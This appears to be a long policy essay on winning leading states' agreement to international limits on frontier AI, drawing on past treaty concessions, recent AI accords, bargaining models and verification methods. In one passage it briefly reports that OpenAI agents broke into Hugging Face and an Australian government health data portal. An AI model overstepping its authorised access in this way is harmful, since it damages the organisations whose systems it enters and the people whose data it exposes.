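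The threat to American exports worked partly because the United States had little to lose by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1985, long before the treaty was ready, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing chemical weapons. The prospect of losing $600 million a year in exports was enough to keep the chemical industry interested, but a loss of that size would hardly matter to AI companies that spend hundreds of billions on data centres.

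### How Russia sold its signature on Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries. Its rule for entering into force, unlike that of the chemical weapons ban, gave one country a lot of bargaining power. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrialised countries that together had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*.

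To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrialized countries that had produced at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36%. After President George W. Bush abandoned the protocol in 2001, the remaining countries could together reach about 64%, but only 47% without Russia, which had produced 17%. Russia's emissions mattered less to the climate than America's, but Russia could now keep the protocol from taking effect.

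Russia had already gained a lot from the negotiations. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had cut them by about a third, so it could meet the target without doing anything and sell the spare allowances. In 2001 the other countries also raised the credit it could claim for its forests from about 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year.

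The European Union then offered help on trade. In April 2004 a Carnegie Endowment commentary called the Kyoto Protocol a "big, valuable card" in Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization. A month later the EU backed Russia's membership and dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels, though Russia did agree to double its domestic gas price by 2010. President Putin promised to move faster on ratification, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). India Environment Portal's *Conditional support* quotes a Moscow bank analyst as saying Russia had "clearly traded" its support for concessions.

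Russia ratified that November, and the protocol became binding on 128 parties in February 2005, according to Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 2005* (2004). The linkage succeeded in bringing the agreement into force, but Russia did not need to cut its emissions, and anyone who bought its spare allowances could emit more. Russia refused a new target after 2012. Global emissions kept rising, largely because the protocol did not limit the United States or developing countries such as China.

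An AI treaty with a similar entry rule would let any country able to block it demand more in return for joining. Naming the United States and China in the rule would at least give that power to the countries whose absence would defeat a training limit. A threshold based on compute could give it to a less important country. If the treaty needed members with, say, 20% of the world's frontier compute to take effect, and the United States withdrew, China could set its own terms for joining, even though most of that compute would remain unregulated after it signed.

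### Concessions to a country that stayed outside

The largest changes negotiators made to suit the United States were in the law of the sea. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set rules for shipping, fishing and mining the deep seabed. President Reagan refused to sign it because the mining rules would have made private companies share technology with poorer countries and with an international mining enterprise, and would have limited how much the companies could produce.

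By 1994 enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect that November, but nearly all of them were developing countries. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (1994) explained that industrialised countries were staying out because of the mining rules. The developing countries agreed to change the treaty rather than have one without the companies able to mine the seabed.

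The 1994 agreement removed the compulsory transfer of technology and the production limits. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the body that makes the main decisions about mining, according to UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had*. The United States could block most important decisions with the votes of a few like-minded states. President Clinton wrote in a message to the U.S. Senate that the agreement met the objections of the United States and other industrialised countries.

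Germany, Japan, Britain and most other industrialised countries joined over the next few years. The 1994 agreement satisfied the US government that negotiated and signed it, but the United States has never ratified it or joined the convention, because supporters could not get the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. In 2012, 34 senators said they would vote against it, enough to block approval. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS* lists objections that opponents still had, including to payments to developing countries that seabed mining might harm. George Shultz, who had been Reagan's secretary of state, said that Reagan would have supported ratification once he had won on the mining rules.

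Negotiators also gave the United States its concessions before it had ratified the Law of the Sea Convention. The United States already treats most of the convention's navigation rules as binding custom, so its navy benefits from them without ratification. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. Negotiators on AI could avoid part of this problem by writing concessions that take effect only when the leading state ratifies.

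The United States received an exemption under the global minimum tax rather than a seat. Under an agreement that more than 130 countries reached in 2021, large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. If a company earns $100 million in a tax haven and pays 5%, the haven can collect the missing $10 million itself. If it does not, a country where the company has its parent or a holding company can collect it. If none of those countries does, other countries where the company operates can.

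This design penalised countries that stayed out, because other governments could tax their companies and keep the revenue. It seemed to let other countries begin without the United States, where Congress had never adopted the rules. But in January 2025 President Trump withdrew American support and threatened retaliatory taxes on countries that applied these top-up taxes to American profits, according to the accounting firm PKF. Congress then considered a proposal, known as Section 899, to carry out a version of the threat. In June the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies, and Congress dropped the proposal.

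On 5 January 2026 the OECD, which runs the negotiations, announced that 147 countries and territories had accepted an arrangement along these lines (RSM). Other countries can no longer charge companies with an American parent the top-up under the second and third steps. They can still collect a domestic top-up on profits made on their own territory (EY, 2026). The official reason for the exemption was that American taxes were already strong enough (Mayer Brown, 2026). The text does not name the United States, and other countries could qualify in principle (Simmons & Simmons' *Pillar Two side-by-side arrangements*), but at first only the United States did.

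The tax survived in a weaker form. Milin and Georges criticise the exemption in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, but prefer it to abandoning the tax. The episode is a warning about using penalties in an AI treaty, since the United States answered one with a larger threat and won an exemption. It also suggests that rules tied to territory are easier to keep than rules tied to nationality. If the United States obtained an exemption from an AI treaty, Malaysia might still be able to enforce a training limit on American-owned data centres in Johor.

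### What the pivotal parties received

| Agreement | Party it needed | What that party received | Did it join? | Did the agreement work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Japan | A freeze on Pacific bases, and one extra battleship | Yes, but left in 1936 | Stopped the battleship race for 14 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, Soviet Union and Britain | The right to keep nuclear weapons | Yes | Slowed the spread of weapons but did not bring disarmament |
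| Montreal Protocol | China and India | Money, technology and ten extra years | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | United States | Protection for trade secrets, with industry helping to write the rules | Yes | Ended declared stockpiles, though some attacks followed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Russia | Money to destroy its weapons | Yes | As above |
| Law of the Sea | United States | New mining rules and a guaranteed seat | No | Works for most other countries |
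| Kyoto Protocol | Russia | Help with trade talks, forest credits and an easy target | Yes, until 2012 | Took effect but achieved little |
| Global minimum tax | United States | An exemption from two of three collection rules | No | Continues with weaker coverage |

Under these agreements, cash went to China, India and Russia, which could plausibly say they could not afford to comply. The United States, the richest party, received no cash, but it did get privileges, exemptions and rules it had helped to write. This may only reflect what it asked for. A Dutch or Brazilian government would also have trouble explaining to voters why their taxes should go to the United States. Either way, there is no precedent for a fund large enough to compensate the United States for limiting frontier AI.

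Ratification followed concessions in five of the seven agreements, although that does not show that the concessions caused it. Japan also wanted a smaller American fleet, and Russia stood to make money from Kyoto. Both failures involved the United States, which could keep what it had received without joining. By contrast, part of the Montreal fund's money became available only if more countries joined.

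Penalties probably produced some of the cooperation that people credit to payments. The Montreal Protocol combined payments with trade restrictions, and the trade restrictions in the Chemical Weapons Convention gave American chemical companies a reason to lobby for it. The superpowers both threatened their allies and offered to protect them. But a penalty succeeded against the United States only in the chemical weapons case, where its own industry wanted it to join and its army no longer wanted the weapons.

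The agreements that worked best required the least of their leading members. The United States could replace CFCs cheaply, had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, and kept its nuclear ones. Only the Washington treaty required the strongest powers to give up weapons central to their military plans, which makes it the closest parallel to a training limit. The leading power accepted limits in return for limits on the others, while Japan, which was allowed fewer ships, also asked for a freeze on fortifications in the western Pacific. If an AI treaty left China behind the United States, China might ask for a similar concession, such as a limit on where American forces could use their most advanced AI near its coast.

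### How far the comparison reaches

Seven agreements are too few to give a reliable success rate, and these seven are famous partly because states managed to reach them. A list of treaties leaves out talks that failed before there was anything to sign. In 1946, for example, the United States offered a large concession when it proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had the only bombs.

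*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspection explains many failures to reach arms control agreements. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see can also help an enemy plan an attack. A state may therefore reject an agreement that would otherwise save it money. If this is the main obstacle to an AI treaty, offering more money or votes would not remove it, but a way to measure computing work without exposing military secrets might.

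The cases are not independent either, because negotiators borrowed from earlier treaties and the United States was a central party to all seven. The Senate's power over treaties explains some of the difficulty. China has no equivalent, and in these cases it mainly accepted a privilege after 24 years and took money for changes that did little to weaken its strategic position.

AI also differs from the things these treaties controlled. A battleship took about three years to build in a shipyard that spies could watch, and CFC factories changed little from year to year. When Japan decided to leave the Washington treaty, the required two years' notice gave the other navies time to respond. At the growth rate that Abecassis and colleagues assumed, the cost of a leading AI training run would rise almost sixfold in two years. An AI treaty would need a much shorter notice period, or inspectors who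 could keep working after a leading party announced it was leaving.

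## What the leading states and developers have accepted so far on AI

No government has formally asked the United States or China to sign a limit on training. The requests so far have been much less demanding. In November 2023 both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but required nothing of them. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. Neither the countries nor the companies received concessions in return.

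Later agreements asked for a little more, and some of the leaders refused them.

### A convention with room for American companies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote the first binding treaty on AI. Parties to its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI, for instance by letting people challenge a decision that relied on it. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, which are not members, helped to negotiate the convention, but China took no part.

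The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover companies. In January 2024 the news site Euractiv reported that the United States was leading a group of countries that wanted it to cover only public bodies unless a state chose to go further. The European Commission wanted companies included. The compromise, in Article 3, requires each party to address the risks from private AI, either by applying the treaty's rules to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". A government could argue that voluntary pledges meet this requirement.

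Article 3 also lets parties leave out activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. These exemptions had wider support, including among European governments, whose AI Act makes similar exceptions. The research exemption may matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to systems still in development, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A company could probably train a dangerous model and use it only for its own research without coming under the treaty.

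The United States signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified. The looser rule on companies probably helped win the signature, since American negotiators had asked for something like it. As with the law of the sea, other countries changed a treaty to suit the United States and did not get a binding commitment in return. The presidency changed four months later, so it is hard to know whether a different concession would have secured ratification.

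The negotiators made this concession even though the United States could not legally block the convention, which takes effect once five signatories ratify it, including three members of the Council of Europe. They evidently thought the treaty would be worth much less without the country where most of the leading developers are based.

### What developers signed in Europe

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, who promise to assess dangers such as humans losing control of a model or a model helping someone make biological weapons. They also promise to let outside evaluators test most new models and to report serious incidents. A developer has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to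 report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Five large American developers signed the EU's entire code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts harmful to innovation and objected especially to those on copyright. Meta did not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

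The Commission promised companies a simpler way to show compliance with the AI Act in return for signing the code. In the first year, it would also treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Companies that did not sign could expect more requests for information. The promise was worth having only because the Act would bind companies whether or not they signed, including Meta, which did not.

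The code is therefore better evidence that pressure works than that concessions do. It also shows that a developer's objections may have little to do with safety. xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk but rejected the one on copyright, so a negotiator who put both subjects in one treaty could lose a company's support for the safety rules because of a dispute over copyright.

### Two calls without the leading governments

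In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Australia said that another OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. On 21 September the president of the European Commission and leaders from 20 countries, including Australia, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published. They want companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing by evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. Governments would share reports of serious incidents and develop common standards.

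Their most ambitious request is for UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI reached certain levels of capability. They do not say what those levels are, or whether governments would then have to stop anything.

Two of the governments that signed have some of the leverage that supporters of pressure have in mind. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and the United Arab Emirates is building large data centres. But the call contains no threat to withhold machines or electricity, and it offers the United States and China nothing for joining. Its request that oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits is an inducement for other countries. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did France, though it was soon to host an initiative of its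 own.

President Macron announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries that signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, also counts Japan among the early supporters. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

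The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong, according to the technology site BetaKit. Signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that outsiders can compare models. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* describes a proposal for a kind of flight recorder that would keep an agent's instructions, the tools it used and its intermediate decisions, so that investigators could reconstruct what it had done before an accident.

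The declaration has no penalties or deadlines, and no international body could order a developer to stop a model. Diario Huarpe also describes an unresolved dispute over access. Researchers say they need to examine models thoroughly, while the companies fear exposing weaknesses and trade secrets, and for now the companies control how much anyone sees.

In return, the developers got at most some sympathy for their concerns, and no government promised to cap anyone's liability. Global News reports that the declaration stresses the need for laws that give AI companies "certainty", which hints at the legal protection some of them want, but it also calls for laws to protect citizens if AI causes large-scale damage.

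Whether a company signs seems to depend on who is asking as well as on what they ask for. Six weeks before the Paris Call, Google and Meta had signed the White House accord, which, like the Call, provides for outside evaluation and has no penalties. Google had also signed the EU's more detailed code. The two companies may have disliked something in the Paris text, such as the public comparison of models, or they may have seen little to gain from a European declaration that their own government had not signed.

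### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two leading states, the United States and China, have done more on AI with each other than with anyone else. Their presidents discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed no agreement, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

They got further in Washington in September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title does not mean that the talks concern only systems smarter than people.)

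An incident channel requires little of each side and could help both. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. But the channel is still mostly an intention. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

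VOA, the American public broadcaster, asked specialists what would have to come next. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both governments first need rules making their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other and assign that reporting to technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI, and said that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. The channel could therefore lead to a domestic reporting duty for developers, though a fairly light one.

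The two presidents also agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China plans to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028. If either government had offered trade concessions in exchange for the AI dialogue, this would be a recent example of linkage.

None of the public accounts shows either side accepting an AI commitment in exchange for a trade concession. The tariff cuts are the same size in both directions, so they do not look like something given in return for something else, and the coal purchases favour the United States. The board that handles the tariffs dates from the May summit, which produced nothing on AI. The trade and AI talks may still have helped each other indirectly, because presidents who want a successful summit have reason to reach as many agreements as they can.

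Washington also kept chip export controls, its strongest source of leverage, out of the talks. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that export controls on national security grounds were "off the table", according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). He called the best chips the "crown jewels of American technology", as reported in ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. Greer had also said after the Beijing summit that the two sides did not discuss the controls.

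Beijing did not publicly ask for relief from export controls. The Chinese foreign ministry left them out of its list of eight results from the September summit. Kyle Chan of Brookings found this strange, because Xi had regularly raised the controls with President Biden. He thinks China has grown more confident of making its own chips. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to the Korea Times.

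China's response to the chips it was already allowed to buy supports the same conclusion. By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, but none had been delivered, according to The Standard's *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*. In September Stan reported that the chips were still not being delivered. Yet The Standard also describes Chinese developers rationing access to their models because they lack computing power. Beijing seems to worry that buying American chips would make it dependent on them. If so, an offer of chips in a treaty might be worth less to China than many Americans assume, unless Washington could promise not to cut off the supply.

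### An understanding nobody wrote down

Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of AI.

After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on one application of that principle, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

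Taken literally, the agreement would be the most demanding promise either country has made on AI. Some ships' guns already find and fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, because a person would be too slow. These weapons break the agreement unless switching the gun on counts as a human being "involved", in which case neither army would have to change anything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

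Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The new understanding covers far more decisions but is harder to hold anyone to, and a later president could plausibly deny that it exists. Neither government is known to have given the other anything in exchange for it.

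### What Washington and Beijing say about limits

The Trump administration has objected to international rules on AI since its first weeks. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement of an AI summit in Paris, though 60 countries and organisations supported it (Katz, 2025, *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*). China signed the non-binding statement, which called for more international coordination and for AI that is open, ethical and safe.

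A year later the UN General Assembly voted on appointing a panel of 40 scientists to write reports on AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, the Associated Press reported. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said "we have to be careful", VOA reports.

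Beijing is friendlier to international institutions but no more willing to slow AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that the state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had linked his proposal to tighter curbs on Chinese developers, so Beijing was not responding to an offer of equal restraint.

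Guo spoke more cautiously the next day, saying that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he also described the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. In Washington ten days later, Xi said that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI "under human control" (Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*).

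These statements leave room for an agreement on safeguards, and perhaps for one on inspection. They do not suggest that China would accept a freeze while it is behind. The two governments also disagree about where to negotiate. China wants the UN to lead, whereas the United States voted against even a UN panel that could only write reports.

### Three explanations for the record

The agreements of the last two years differ more in who proposed them than in how much they would cost a leader:

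| Agreement | Hardest demand on a leading state or developer | What the leaders did | What joining brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Address the risks from private AI, by means each state chooses | United States signed but has not ratified; China took no part | Freedom to choose how to treat companies, and exemptions for security, defence and research |
| EU code of practice | Let outsiders test models, and report incidents | Five large American developers signed, xAI signed in part, and Meta refused | An easier way to comply with a law that applied anyway |
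| September call | Accept mandatory testing and explore a new institution | Neither leading state signed | Nothing specific |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Tell the other side about serious incidents | Both agreed | The same information from the other side |
| Paris Call | Allow testing, and shut down failing models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed; Google, Meta and both governments did not | Support for clearer laws |
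| Shenzhen understanding | Keep humans involved in military decisions | Both agreed, according to Bessent | The same promise from the other side |

One explanation is that the leading states and developers accept commitments that demand little of them, even without concessions, and the record supports this fairly well. Both governments agreed to an incident channel because each had something to gain from it, and several developers promised outside testing in return for little more than goodwill. A negotiator who wanted only incident reports and shared testing methods would have no reason to offer the leaders money or chips.

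But the United States rejected the Paris statement of 2025, the UN panel and the Paris Call, even though all three would have required almost nothing of it. It accepted similar or greater commitments when it dealt directly with China. American officials may fear that a harmless panel would later recommend limits, or they may simply object to putting a UN or European body in charge. Offering the United States something in return for joining would do little about either concern. Negotiating in a different forum might do more, provided that China agreed.

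A second explanation is that the leaders refuse commitments that require sacrifices, whatever anyone offers. There is hardly any evidence on this, because nobody has tested it with a formal proposal. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", and Beijing rejected calls to slow down, but both were responding to company executives, and neither was considering a treaty under which its rival would stop too. Public refusals are also a poor guide to what a government would accept in private, because a government hoping to win concessions for slowing down would not start by saying that it wanted to slow down.

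The third explanation, that nobody has yet offered the leaders a serious bargain, describes the situation accurately. No group of countries has proposed compensating the United States, and the United States kept chips out of its talks with China. But the lack of an offer may itself be a sign that the leaders have little desire for an agreement. A president who badly wanted inspectors in Chinese data centres would probably have asked what Beijing wanted in return. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations between the two countries allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to settle.

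The second and third explanations therefore predict nearly the same events. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Washington would refuse a training limit whatever it was offered and that it would accept one in return for enough concessions. A government that would always refuse might be 90% likely to vote against the UN panel, while one holding out for a better offer might be 60% likely to do so. After seeing Washington vote against the panel, the observer should raise the probability that it would always refuse from 50% to only 60%. Most of the record is similarly weak evidence, because both kinds of government would have turned down what others have proposed so far.

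The incident channel does not help distinguish the explanations either, because each government would want one whether or not it was willing to limit training. The Council of Europe convention is the closest to a test of concessions, because the United States asked for changes, got much of what it wanted and signed. But the changes removed most of the burdens the treaty might have placed on it, so the signature does not show that concessions can persuade a leading state to accept real ones.

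We would learn more from a modest proposal that still required a real sacrifice. Another government could suggest, for example, that the United States and China each open one large data centre to inspectors from the other. If both agreed without receiving anything else in return, that would support the view that shared danger is enough. If one refused at first but then accepted in return for chips or tariff cuts, concessions would have made the difference. A refusal regardless of the concessions offered would count against both views.

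States will have chances to negotiate on AI at several upcoming meetings. The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to put AI near the top of the agenda, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The UN's dialogue on governing AI is due to meet in New York the same year.

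## Whether a bargain would hold as power shifts

A bargain struck at one of these meetings would have to last for years while AI kept changing how much each side needed the other. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, where nobody can rely on a promise because its maker will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

### Why a good deal can fail

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the idea to explain why countries fight wars that leave both worse off. A country that is growing stronger might like to promise its neighbour not to demand more later, but nobody could enforce the promise, so the neighbour may attack while it still has the advantage. Before 1914, Russian leaders might have wished to promise not to endanger Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Fearon thinks the promise was not even worth proposing, because once Russia's army had grown,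 Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy. Better dialogue would not solve the problem in his model, because each side already understands the other's motives perfectly.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a rising party can credibly offer only what it can hand over now plus whatever it will be unable to keep for itself later. If that total is less than the other party can secure by using its power now, the two will not reach a deal. Powell wrote about wars and coups, but the argument also applies to a race to build AI, which is another wasteful way to secure a share.

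In a two-year example, a leader asks a rival to close its frontier programme. If both race, each ends up with 40. If the rival stops, the leader's project produces 20 in the first year and 100 in the second. The leader promises to pay the rival 50 in the second year, which would leave both better off than racing. By then, however, the rival has fallen so far behind that the leader can keep 85 of the 100 whatever the rival does, so the leader has no reason to pay more than 15.

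| | Leader gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 40 | 40 |
| The leader keeps its promise | 70 | 50 |
| The leader pays only what it has to | 105 | 15 |
| The leader also hands over everything from the first year | 85 | 35 |

The rival expects this, so it refuses the deal and both race. Even an offer of all the first year's output would not persuade it. Powell shows more generally that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the parties gain by cooperating. Here the leader's position improves by 45, from the 40 it could get by racing to the 85 it could secure a year later, while cooperation adds only 40 to the total. If AI improved a little more slowly and the leader could secure only 80, the rival could count on 20 now and 20 later, and the deal would barely hold.

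A leader paid to pause could also extend its lead during the pause. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on training compute does not stop progress, because developers keep improving their algorithms and data. The United States could take the money for three years, spend those years improving its algorithms, and then leave the agreement with a larger lead than it started with.

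Beijing has some grounds to worry that a bargain might not hold as power shifts. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues advise Washington to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in international negotiations. They also want Washington to prepare for agreements with China, and they may well be right that a bigger lead would allow more time for safety. But a Chinese official could read the same advice as a plan to negotiate once China has nothing left to bargain with. China has already objected to safety measures that could keep it from catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

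Paying in chips creates a further problem because chips are a source of power. Powell compares such cases to bargaining over the Golan Heights, where whoever gains the ground can demand more. Fearon showed in later work that such bargaining need not end in war if each concession shifts power only slightly. A sudden shift is more dangerous, but Powell finds that it must be fairly large to make war certain. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what the two sides want, for example, a concession must raise one side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Whether a shipment of chips could shift power that much depends on whether AI has thresholds, such as the point at which it can do most of its own research.

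Fearon's remedy is for the rising party to give away some of its new strength, or limit it. European states that gained territory were often expected to let their rivals gain some too. An AI leader could let its rival keep enough chips and engineers to restart its programme. If that guaranteed the rival 20 in the second year of the example, the deal would hold. But a rival able to restart quickly could also break the training limit more easily.

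### Why the countries that pay may leave

The countries paying for a concession might also break their promises. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) distinguishes between an agreement that benefits its members and one they have no incentive to leave. It finds that usually only some of the negotiating countries will join a stable agreement. Members can use their gains to pay others to join, but enlarging the group this way requires some form of commitment.

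A simple model shows why. Ten identical countries each gain 1 from every unit of pollution that any of them cuts, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. Countries outside the agreement cut 1 unit each. Members count one another's gains, so in an agreement of three, each cuts 3 units.

Each of the three members then gets 11.5, and none would gain by leaving. The outsiders get 15.5 because they benefit from the members' cuts without sharing the burden. If a fourth country joined, each member would get 14. The newcomer would be 1.5 worse off than before, but the other three could make up its loss by paying it 0.5 each and still have 13.5, up from 11.5. But any one of the three could then leave, let the newcomer take its place, and get 15.5. The larger agreement therefore holds only if the original members have bound themselves to stay.

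Countries that have committed to cooperate can pay for much wider cooperation. Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1993), in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, set out conditions under which a committed group can use its own gains to pay less committed countries, so that together they cut emissions by the amount that is best for the world. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that this result follows almost trivially from assuming commitment, and that countries cannot simply be assumed to be committed when an agreement has no outside enforcer.

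In an AI agreement, this temptation would be greater for the countries that pay than for the leaders. If the United States left, the agreement would probably end, so it could not benefit from other countries' restraint for long. If Canada stopped contributing to a compensation fund, the other contributors might well cover its share, and Canadians would be as safe as before. The United States would therefore have reason to ask for several years' money in advance. Finus points out that even the Montreal Protocol, which paid poorer countries to take part, had a large backlog of payments.

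### What inspectors could check

A promise to stop training is worth more if the other side can check whether it is being kept. But Coe and Vaynman argue that the information a state reveals to prove its compliance may also endanger its security.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article on new technology and arms control, identifies three things that affect this trade-off: how much a state can observe by itself, how well the other state can control what it reveals, and how easily that other state can hide things. Satellites can find a large data centre without anyone's permission, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. An inspector inside can look for undeclared equipment, but might also learn how a developer trains its models or where the building's defences are weakest.

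An article in War on the Rocks warns that the comparison with nuclear weapons has a limit. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that each could destroy the other. A country that expected AI to give it a lasting monopoly would have less reason to settle for a balance, however good the inspections were.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, examines what the two leaders could check in November 2026. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It concludes that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries need more research, testing and work with officials and companies. Neither government could therefore buy a finished system for checking a training limit.

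Some of the tools for verifying an agreement exist. Auditors can visit a declared site, count its chips and interview its staff, if the host lets them in. Employees can report violations. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the ways to check developers' claims, since companies' own reports are no substitute for outside oversight. Cryptography could reduce how much outsiders need to see. As Lawfare explains, an American company could run an agreed test on its private data and give China only the result, along with proof that it ran the right test on the right data. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a Chinese specialist at Tsinghua University, also expects such methods to let outsiders confirm facts about a model without seeing its weights.

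Many of these tools work only on a small scale so far. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that even an inspector standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special equipment. Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips have a feature called confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is using it and can help prove what program ran. According to the report, this is good enough today for a limited number of calculations that are not very sensitive. Checking the most secret ones would take serious investment in data-centre security, and the training runs that matter most to a treaty are among companies' most closely guarded secrets.

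The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks states could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Verification would cover large training runs much better than research on algorithms, which a few people can do on ordinary computers. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare for such checks.

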